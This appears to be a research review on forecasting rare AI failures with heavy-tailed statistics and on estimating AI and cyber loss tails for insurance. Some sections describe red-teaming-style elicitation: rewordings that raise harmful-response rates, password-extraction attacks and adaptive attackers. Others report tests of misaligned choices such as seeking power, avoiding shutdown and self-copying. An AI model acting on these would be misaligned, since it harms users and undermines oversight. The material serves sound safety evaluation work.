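If $b = 0.3$ and the tasks resemble those in the benchmark, a model that has failed $n$ times at a randomly chosen task has about a 50% chance of succeeding by attempt $10n$, whether $n$ is 100 or 1,000. A string of failures is therefore weak evidence that a task is beyond the model. But a success is only useful in practice if someone can recognise the correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. Analyses such as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) begin by assuming a perfect way to check answers.

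Without an assumption about the hardest tasks, the failure rate after more attempts can only be predicted within a wide range. Singh and Singh show that if average failure after $n$ attempts is $q$, then after a larger number $k$ it must lie between $q^{k/n}$ and $q$. For example, if a model fails on 20% of tasks after 100 attempts, a power law with $b = 0.3$ predicts 10% after 1,000. Without the power law, the 20% figure is consistent with any failure rate from one in ten million to 20%. Knowing how often the model succeeded on each task narrows that range, but success rates below 1 in 10,000 are hard to measure even with the largest public data sets. Some of the most important applications, such as estimating rare harmful outputs, depend on rates that low.

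## How do rare failures become likely when a system is widely used?

A failure with a probability of one in a million per query has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 test queries. In a billion queries, it should happen about 1,000 times. If every query has the same independent failure probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

A test with a million queries would miss a one-in-a-million failure 37% of the time. A developer would need about three million queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

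A system can therefore pass a test without a single failure and still fail many times in wide use. After 1,000 queries without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, which would allow three million failures in a billion queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day, so even very rare failures will happen. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) likewise expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent after release.

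### Some queries are much riskier than others

Queries differ in how likely they are to fail. Suppose that 999,999 queries each fail with a probability of one in ten million, and one more query fails half the time. If users send each query once, the expected number of failures is 0.6, and the one bad query accounts for 0.5 of that. A developer who measured the exact failure probabilities of 1,000 random queries would almost certainly miss the bad one and so underestimate the expected total by a factor of six.

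Angell and colleagues measured how much a model's response to the same query can vary. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without tricks to get round the model's safety training. They used another model to judge whether each response was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response when the model always picks its most likely next word | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 random samples |
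|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Errors by the judge could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge makes such errors much less often, at least with Olmo's style of refusal. These errors therefore probably don't explain most of the figure for Llama-3.1-8B.

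Small changes in wording can also make a harmful response much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request for help with spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select overestimates, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, the share that produced at least one harmful response in 100 samples rose from 5% with the original wording to 31% with the worst rewording.

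### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory deals with the largest values in a sample, and statisticians use it to estimate the chance of values beyond any yet observed. One approach studies sample maxima. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one value is at most $x$, the probability that all $n$ independent values are at most $x$ is $F(x)^n$. When the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable shape as $n$ grows, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem restricts that shape to a single family:

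$$G(z) = \exp\left[-(1+\xi z)^{-1/\xi}\right]$$

The shape parameter $\xi$ determines how the record grows:

| Shape | Name of the limit | Distributions that lead to it | Effect of ten times the data on the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi > 0$ | Fréchet | Power laws, with tail exponent $a = 1/\xi$ | Multiplies it by about $10^{1/a}$ |
| $\xi = 0$ | Gumbel | Exponential, normal, lognormal | For an exponential, adds a fixed amount |
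| $\xi < 0$ | Reverse Weibull | Uniform and some others with an upper limit | Brings it closer to the limit |

The other approach uses every value above a high threshold $u$, which wastes less data than keeping only the maximum of each sample. For most distributions with a stable limit for the maximum, the amounts by which values exceed the threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

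$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ is the same shape parameter as before. When $\xi = 0$, the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$. For an exact power law, the generalised Pareto holds exactly above any threshold $u \ge x_{\min}$, with $\xi = 1/a$ and $\sigma = u/a$.

In their basic form, both approaches assume that the values are independent and come from one distribution. The analyst must also use values far enough into the tail for the limit to be a good approximation, while keeping enough of them to estimate $\xi$. Choosing $x_{\min}$ for a power law involves a similar tradeoff.

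A tail can approach its limiting shape slowly. A lognormal has $\xi = 0$ in the limit, but for the lognormal with an 80/20 split described earlier, the best-fitting $\xi$ is about 0.45 at 100 times the median and still about 0.19 at a million times the median. An analyst with data near 100 times the median could reasonably conclude that the tail was a power law with an exponent of about 2.2.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

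*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used extreme value theory to predict failures that do not occur in testing. It estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows a particular behaviour. A query whose first response was harmless can have a measurable probability, such as 0.1%, so a test without failures still contains information about risk.

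A probability cannot exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score without an upper limit, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail, which corresponds to the Gumbel case. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a higher score, then

$$\ln S(\psi) = c - a\psi$$

They fit this line to the ten highest test scores and extend it. Setting $S$ equal to $1/n$ gives the probability $p_n$ that only one query in $n$ exceeds:

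$$-\ln p_n = K\,n^{-1/a}$$

where $K$ is a constant. Equivalently, the quantity $1/(-\ln p)$ has a power-law tail with exponent $a$, although $p$ itself is bounded.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase does the same. It predicts a probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000, 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million.

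With only ten scores, an error of a third in $1/a$ would not be unusual, and it could move the last forecast to anywhere between about 2% and 16%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Sampling thousands of responses to every query would have taken a lot of compute, so they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. For misaligned actions, they gave a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

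The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and up to 90,000 others to represent deployment. To estimate the chance of at least one failure, they repeatedly sampled queries to simulate deployments of up to 500,000 queries. As a baseline, they fitted a lognormal distribution to $-\ln p$ for all the test queries. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

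| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: probability for the riskiest instructions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of instructions that cause a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

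The forecasts varied widely in accuracy. The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest misuse query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten.

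Jones and colleagues found that their extreme-value method underestimated the riskiest misuse query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a lognormal. This is useful in safety testing because an underestimate gives false reassurance. But the comparison doesn't show that the tail isn't lognormal. The lognormal fits the middle of the data, while the extreme-value method fits only the top ten scores, so part of the method's advantage may come from ignoring ordinary queries. A lognormal fitted only to the highest scores would have been a better test of the tail's shape.

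The probability of one fixed sentence is also a poor measure of harm, since a model could give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and looked for the key word anywhere in the response. Their forecasts for the riskiest query had an average error of 0.17 on a base-10 log scale, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47, or a factor of about 3, for using the highest probability in the test. The forecasts covered deployments of at most 10,000 queries.

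Jones and colleagues found that a deployment could be likely to produce at least one failure even when no single query had a high elicitation probability, because many small probabilities add up.

They expect the method to work for much larger deployments, since forecasting for billions of queries only requires extending the line further. But their tests extended it by at most about three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend it by six. Over that longer range, a bend in the tail could cause much larger errors.

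### Measuring very small probabilities

These forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure by sampling. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change by weighting each response. For $k$ sampled responses $x_i$, the estimate is

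$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives harmful responses one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives the same responses one time in ten. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 would be harmful, and each would count as a thousandth of a response. The estimate would then be $50/1{,}000/500$, which is the correct one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the estimate would usually be zero.

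A badly chosen unsafe model can give very unreliable estimates, because a few responses may receive enormous weights. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the unsafe model with the original or switch back to the original partway through a response. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. This comparison can't confirm their smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion, because 10,000 ordinary samples would almost never include a response that rare.

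They then tested whether estimates for some queries predict the risk from others. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to testing and 70% to deployment. For any probability $\tau$, they calculated the chance that at least one of $n$ deployment queries would exceed it as $1-F(\tau)^n$, where $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries at or below $\tau$. The predictions closely matched the results for the deployment queries.

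This task is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the calculation does not extrapolate, so it gives zero probability to anything above the highest test value. With this split, the riskiest query has a 70% chance of being in the deployment set. If Angell and colleagues divided individual rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every original request had versions in both sets. The test therefore shows that the estimates are consistent, but provides little evidence about new kinds of query. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in Jones and colleagues' method, which would be a more demanding test.

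Their approach also requires access to the model's internals. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need to build an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift sampling effort towards partial responses that look more likely to end in the rare event, but they still use the model's internal activity to choose those responses.

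The best estimator can depend on how heavily different errors are penalized. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare output often found none and estimated its probability as zero. Their own method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized similarly, but an older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

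### Rare kinds of query and training for predictability

More accurate probabilities do not help if the test lacks the most dangerous kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous prompt that makes up one in 100 million queries. A test with a million queries would probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about 100.

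They divide the error in Jones and colleagues' forecast into three main parts. Random variation in the ten highest scores makes the forecast slightly too high on average. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. If a dangerous kind of query appears in deployment but not in the test, the forecast will be too low. A generalised Pareto fit may correct for some of the curvature, but no fit to the test scores can reveal a kind of query that the test doesn't contain.

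Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. In the worst case for each model, the typical underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no clear trend by model size. On a similar measure for one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer can't correct the forecast with a fixed safety margin if the direction of the error changes with the size of the test.

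They propose training the model so that the forecast is accurate. At each training step, they split a set of tasks into a small test and a large deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. Training could reduce this error by making the model riskier, so their main method blocks adjustments that would directly raise a task's risk score.

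They tested the method in a game where users try to make a small language model reveal a password. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60, or about eight for the error itself. Directly training the model not to reveal the password reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six, although both methods lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the forecasting method did about as well as ordinary training for better performance, with factors of 14 and 15.

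Results on real prompts were more modest. In the first experiments, both the new method and direct safety training broke the models, which often replied with strings of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence. A gentler version kept the models working and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, improving results on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on frontier models.

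### When deployment differs from the test

The basic forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users may find new uses for a model, but hope that past queries will often be representative. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this hope in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, generated new responses with the model due for release, and compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates after release.

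For GPT-5.4, the largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking". The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model. If the simulation had reproduced the environment perfectly, changes in users' conversations would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the study was only likely to detect new misbehaviour at rates above about three in 100,000, so it provides little evidence about failures at one in a million.

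A small overall change in queries between testing and deployment can have a large effect on the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures and still have very different extremes. They also give a condition under which a developer can allow for the change. If queries above any high risk score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can forecast for ten times as many queries.

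That condition is hard to guarantee when users search for failures. Suppose one query in a million uses a wording that fails half the time. A billion queries would produce about 500 failures from that wording. If someone publishes the wording and its share rises to one query in 10,000, the same number of queries would produce about 50,000 failures, even though the model has not changed. An attacker can also send one promising query repeatedly, just as repeated attempts help a model solve a difficult problem.

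Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. They argue that the alternative, deliberately searching for harmful queries, can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by searching in the wrong place. They suggest monitoring elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as queries change. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a known shift in which the tests contained only the mildest kind of attack and deployment contained stronger kinds. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 before training, and training on the same shift reduced it by a factor of about 59. That training required examples of the stronger attacks, so the result does not show that the method can handle attacks nobody anticipated.

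### When failures are not independent

An AI agent's actions depend on one another, because one mistake can affect everything it does next. Copies of the same agent may also share instructions, tools or information, so they may fail together. Suppose agents take a million actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If they come in groups of 1,000 that always fail together, the chance is 0.1%, but any failure comes with 999 others. In both cases, the expected number of failures is one.

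Extreme value theory can handle some forms of dependence. In many sequences where extreme values cluster, the maximum of $n$ values behaves like the maximum of $\theta n$ independent ones, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. In the example, $\theta$ is 0.001. Estimating $\theta$ requires records of which actions occurred together, which a collection of separate test queries doesn't contain.

The three studies mostly avoid the problem. Jones and colleagues tested multiple-choice answers rather than sequences of actions. Angell and colleagues used single responses but proposed extending their method to conversations by simulating the user's reply at each step. In their maze experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum gave each complete attempt one risk score, so the steps within an attempt could depend on each other. The attempts were still independent, unlike those of agents that exchange messages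 or work on the same files.

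## Are the losses from AI failures heavy-tailed?

Nobody appears to have fitted a severity distribution to losses caused by AI. Public databases count incidents and rate their severity, but don't measure losses in a common unit such as dollars or deaths. Most claims about the tail therefore rely on losses from cyber attacks or on theory.

### What the incident databases contain

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* comes closest to a severity distribution. It rates ten kinds of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker in June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents scored 1 and only 10 scored 5.

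Ratings rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another, and the tail exponent depends on that. If each rating stands for a loss ten times as large as the rating below, a loss rated 5 is 10,000 times as large as one rated 1. About 0.7% of incidents are rated 5, which implies a tail exponent of 0.54. The exponent would be 1.14 if each step were a factor of three, and 1.81 if it were a factor of two. Since the mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less, the same ratings are compatible with either an infinite or a finite mean.

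Giudici and colleagues use only the order of the ratings. Their Gini indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the five ratings, not how unevenly harm is spread over incidents. Environmental harm has the most concentrated ratings, with 0.461 on one index. That index would be 0.462 if every incident had the lowest rating, so the high value mostly reflects how many incidents did negligible environmental harm. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity.

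The ratings can be wrong. An automated tool assigns them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of incidents with self-driving vehicles were coded as "negligible" or "minor". Neither the fatal Tesla Autopilot crash of 2016 nor the death caused by an Uber test car in 2018 was coded as severe. Errors like these distort estimates of the tail most when they affect the worst incidents, because a handful of those cases determines the tail.

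Incident databases also depend on publicity, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among their main limitations. If journalists are more likely to cover large losses, the tail will look heavier than it is, as it does in a database of notable models. A count of entries is also a poor measure of total losses, because one entry may describe a single customer's refund and another may describe harm to thousands of people.

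Companies and insurers may have better data, but little of it is public or even identifiable. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* found that companies describe AI risks in their filings in generic terms, with little about how often incidents occur or how much they cost. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that neither include nor exclude AI ("silent coverage"). Insurers have not priced this risk and often don't ask customers about it.

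*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure AI agents, uses cyber incidents to make up for missing data on AI losses. Its loss categories cover 10,036 of the 10,037 incidents in a public database. According to the paper, this supports the categories but not any estimate of how often AI claims occur. It uses dollar losses only to check that its severity scale is plausible.

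### Data breaches and the infinite mean

Cyber losses are the closest measured comparison to losses from AI failures. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) analyzes 956 data breaches, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. Each breach is measured by the number of personal records lost, such as credit card or social security numbers. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes fitted a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The largest breach, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million records, so the fitted tail spans a factor of over 1,000.

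The number of breaches grew very quickly until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of their sizes hardly changed. It was also similar for companies, universities, government agencies and medical organisations. Maillart and Sornette tested the power law against a stretched exponential, which is more flexible, and found that the power law was sufficient for breaches of more than 70,000 records, though that comparison doesn't rule out a lognormal.

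An exponent of 0.7 implies an infinite mean. Ten times as many breaches typically expose about 27 times as many records ($10^{1/0.7}$), so the average breach becomes about 2.7 times as large. The total number of records exposed is on average about 3.3 times the number exposed in the largest breach ($1/(1-0.7)$).

The total would grow faster than the number of breaches even if attackers and defences never changed, because a longer record has more chances to include an enormous breach. Maillart and Sornette, however, take this growth as a sign that privacy is becoming less secure.

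This growth eventually stops at a finite upper limit, because no breach can expose more records than an organisation holds. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches increased with the size of the organisation. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, report that later data show a significant upper limit, which they attribute to the size of the largest existing collection of data.

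If the limit is a billion records, a power law with an exponent of 0.7 and a minimum of 70,000 has a mean of about 2.7 million records and a median of about 190,000. Raising the limit to ten billion roughly doubles the mean, to 5.6 million. The largest breach would approach the lower limit after roughly 800 breaches above the minimum, and the higher limit after about 4,000. With far more breaches than that, the total number of records exposed would grow roughly in proportion to the number of breaches. The limit can also rise as companies collect more data.

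The resulting forecasts span a wide range. In mid-2018, Wheatley and colleagues put the median forecast for US records exposed by hacking over the next six months at 0.5 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion, which would have doubled the historical total. The actual number was close to the median, which is encouraging, but one six-month result near the median can't show whether the 5% estimate was right.

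### From records to dollars

Large breaches cost less per record than small ones. Wheatley and colleagues cite an estimate by Jacobs that cost is proportional to the number of records to the power of 0.76. If so, a tail exponent of 0.7 for records becomes $0.7/0.76 = 0.92$ for costs, and ten times as many breaches cost about 12 times as much in total, instead of the 27 times expected if cost were proportional to records. With the uncertainty in Maillart and Sornette's exponent, the exponent for costs is between about 0.79 and 1.05, so the mean cost could be infinite or finite.

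Even this conversion is shaky, because the power law starts at 70,000 records and Jacobs used cost data from breaches of up to 100,000, so almost the whole tail is outside the range of that data.

Studies that measure losses directly in dollars often fit a lognormal distribution to them. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fitted one with a median of \$108,000 and a mean of \$16.8 million. The mean is about 160 times the median, and more than 90% of losses fall below it.

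This lognormal has a $\sigma$ of about 3.2 and can easily be mistaken for a power law with an infinite mean. The slope of its survival function on logarithmic axes is about $-0.65$ at \$20 million and $-0.84$ at \$176 million, and only reaches $-1.06$ at about \$2 billion. Its mean is finite, but slightly over half of the mean comes from the one event in 1,000 that costs more than \$2 billion. An insurer using the lognormal would still depend on a part of the distribution with very little data.

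*Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022) compared lognormal, Weibull and Pareto fits for three kinds of cyber loss and adopted the lognormal. The samples contained only 38, 388 and 126 losses above zero. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) rejected a lognormal for all events together. When it tested event types separately, it could not reject a lognormal, a generalised Pareto or a log-logistic (whose tail is a power law) for all but one type.

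Mixing different kinds of event may have caused the rejection, but the separate tests also use less data and so have less power to reject anything. The dollar figures support a very heavy tail but don't show whether the mean loss is finite.

### Cyber kittens and a \$100 billion loss

Insurers worry most about a single event that causes losses at thousands of companies. Such catastrophes are too rare to fit a distribution to, so *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) looks at smaller events of the same kind. A "cyber kitten" hits more than one organisation and costs less than \$1 billion, while a "cyber cat" costs at least that much. If both follow one power law, insurers can use data on kittens to estimate how often cats will occur.

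Henderson and colleagues used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and losses with a shared cause. They found more than 150 shared events, linked to over 5,000 claims. They checked 600 claims by hand and found four errors. Deductibles and policy limits make insured losses a poor measure of an event's size, so they counted victims instead and gave more weight to claims from years with fewer claims in the data. All four known cyber catastrophes from the period ranked among the ten largest events.

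The power law passed the test of fit (p = 0.524). The density exponent was 1.74, so the tail exponent is 0.74, and an event with at least ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times as rare. (The paper prints $10^{-1.74}$ in this calculation, but its answer is correct for $10^{-0.74}$.) When Henderson and colleagues fitted 10,000 resampled versions of the data, a lognormal and a power law with a cut-off both fitted slightly better on average than the pure power law, though not significantly.

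About 150 events are too few to decide between these distributions, so the paper claims only that a power law is plausible. It uses a pure power law for the worst case.

Henderson and colleagues convert victims into dollars by assuming that losses rise in proportion to victims. They start from the 2023 attack through the file-transfer program MOVEit, which had the most victims and cost about \$1 billion. An event 100 times as large would cost \$100 billion, or \$200 billion if they round MOVEit up to \$2 billion. Their average estimate is one such event every 206 years, or a chance of about 0.5% a year.

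The standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years, three times the average. Averaging the years between events also makes the risk look smaller than averaging the annual chances. For example, if half the fits gave 50 years and the other half gave 362, the average would be 206 years, but the average annual chance would be 1.1%, or about one event every 88 years.

The historical record also suggests a higher risk than the fitted law predicts. The law predicts one event at least ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but Henderson and colleagues count nine, by cost, in the 28 years from 1998. They respond to this mismatch by noting that most of the losses occurred before 2005, and that only one later event is ten times as large as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which cost \$1.7 billion. These points are fair, but they raise them after finding the mismatch, and old events may be the best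 available guide to what a rare catastrophe looks like.

### Does crossing a threshold produce a power law?

Without loss data, some researchers have tried to derive a heavy tail from the way AI might fail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers a control parameter $\alpha$, which could stand for computing resources or the intensity of attacks. Below a critical value $\alpha_c$, the system stays near a safe state and the loss $Y$ is zero. Above it, the system moves to a different state and causes a loss. Since $\alpha$ varies at random, Perrier writes the chance of a loss above $y$ as

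$$P(Y > y) = P(\alpha \ge \alpha_c + \eta(y))$$

According to the theorem, the offset $\eta(y)$ shrinks to zero for large losses and the tail resembles a Pareto distribution. But in the proof, the offset is proportional to $y^{1/c}$, where $c$ is a positive constant, so it grows with $y$.

With a growing offset, larger losses require larger values of $\alpha$, and the loss is proportional to $(\alpha-\alpha_c)^c$. Any heavy tail in the losses therefore comes from the assumed distribution of $\alpha$ rather than from the threshold. With $c = 1$, a power-law tail for $\alpha$ gives a power-law tail for losses, an exponential tail gives an exponential one, and an upper limit on $\alpha$ gives an upper limit on losses.

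The offset would shrink if the loss were proportional to $(\alpha-\alpha_c)^{-c}$, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ falls toward the threshold $\alpha_c$. Losses would then exceed $y$ only when $\alpha$ was within a distance proportional to $y^{-1/c}$ above the threshold. The chance of this is roughly proportional to the distance, so losses would have a power-law tail with exponent $1/c$ for almost any distribution of $\alpha$. However, this mechanism requires a system that barely crosses the threshold to do the most damage, and it is hard to see why that would be true of computing resources or attacks.

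Perrier's worked example uses the potential $x^3 - \alpha x$, whose stable state above the threshold is $x = \sqrt{\alpha/3}$. This state starts at zero and rises continuously with $\alpha$, so crossing the threshold slightly causes a small change rather than a jump. Perrier calls the model a toy and does not fit it to data.

### Borrowing a distribution from another hazard

Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes a more practical method, in which a company divides a process into stages and uses the distribution of losses or delays at each stage without AI as a "lookalike" for the AI version. In one example, an AI-controlled robot replaces a conventional machine in a warehouse. The model draws from the old machine's distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from a heavy-tailed generalised Pareto distribution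 with probability $\varepsilon$.

Experts choose $\varepsilon$ and the shape of the heavy tail, so the model can't provide evidence that the tail is heavy. If the distribution they choose has an infinite mean, the whole mixture does too, even if $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion.

Perrier proposes updating the numbers as data arrive, which is sensible but slow. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000, a company needs about 30,000 cases to observe 30 from the heavy tail, and even then an estimated exponent of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.13. A second version of the method starts with the old distribution and replaces it if new data fit badly. This avoids assuming a heavy tail without evidence, but it would not account for a rare catastrophic failure until one happened.

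The result also depends on which hazard seems most similar to AI. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found a tail exponent of about 0.7 for nuclear accidents costing more than \$30 million. *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) reports exponents from 0.76 in mining to 1.15 in arts and recreation, with most industries near 1. If these are tail exponents, the mean is infinite in mining and finite in arts and recreation. The workplace study used only $R^2$ to assess its fits, which is weak evidence for a power law.

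Nuclear power gives a good reason to look at similar hazards. Engineers' safety analyses had implied an exponent above 2, and so a finite mean and variance, but the recorded losses had a much heavier tail. A model built from known component failures can leave out the combinations that cause the worst accidents. AI developers could make the same mistake, although we can't infer the size of their error from the nuclear exponent.

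### Are the largest AI losses growing?

Incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses appear to be rising, a combination that Trout and colleagues describe as "signs of thickening tails".

For the first trend, they built an index of incidents from press reports, lawsuits and the safety disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic. They built a second index, of use, from user numbers, messages, text processed and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose 3.8-fold and use rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one data source gives a fall of between 69% and 89%.

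The direction is fairly stable, but the index may not measure reliability. Journalists probably lose interest in similar mistakes after many reports, and lawsuits take time to file. Excluding both press reports and lawsuits would make the incident index rise 146-fold, more than use did. Trout and colleagues attribute this rise to missing data for 2023, and say the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

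The evidence for larger losses consists of individual cases. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, claiming it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Families have since filed wrongful-death suits that Trout and colleagues think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

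Record losses can grow because there are more incidents, even if the tail gets no thicker. With 3.8 times as many incidents, the largest loss would typically grow 6.7-fold if the tail exponent stayed at 0.7, and 2.4-fold if it stayed at 1.5. To show that the tail had changed, researchers would need the sizes of many losses from each year. Several of the examples are also claims that no court has decided.

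The two trends could still make AI more expensive to insure. If incidents rose 3.8-fold and losses had an exponent of 0.7, total losses would also typically rise 6.7-fold, even though each use had become about 80% less likely to cause an incident. New capabilities could add to this by causing types of loss that older systems could not. Trout and colleagues give the example of models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. That is a good reason to expect a higher maximum possible loss, but a higher maximum does not determine the shape of the tail below it.

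### Why pooling can fail

Insurance normally works because pooling many independent risks makes the average loss more predictable. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years. The table compares the capital needed per policy for one policy alone and for 100 independent policies. These figures exclude the expected loss when it is finite. If losses follow a power law with exponent $a$, pooling $n$ policies multiplies the capital needed per policy by roughly $n^{1/a-1}$.

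| Distribution of losses | Capital per policy after pooling 100 policies |
|---|---|
| Normal | one-tenth |
| Power law, $a = 1.5$ | about one-fifth |
| Power law, $a = 1$ | about the same |
| Power law, $a = 0.7$ | about 7 times as much |

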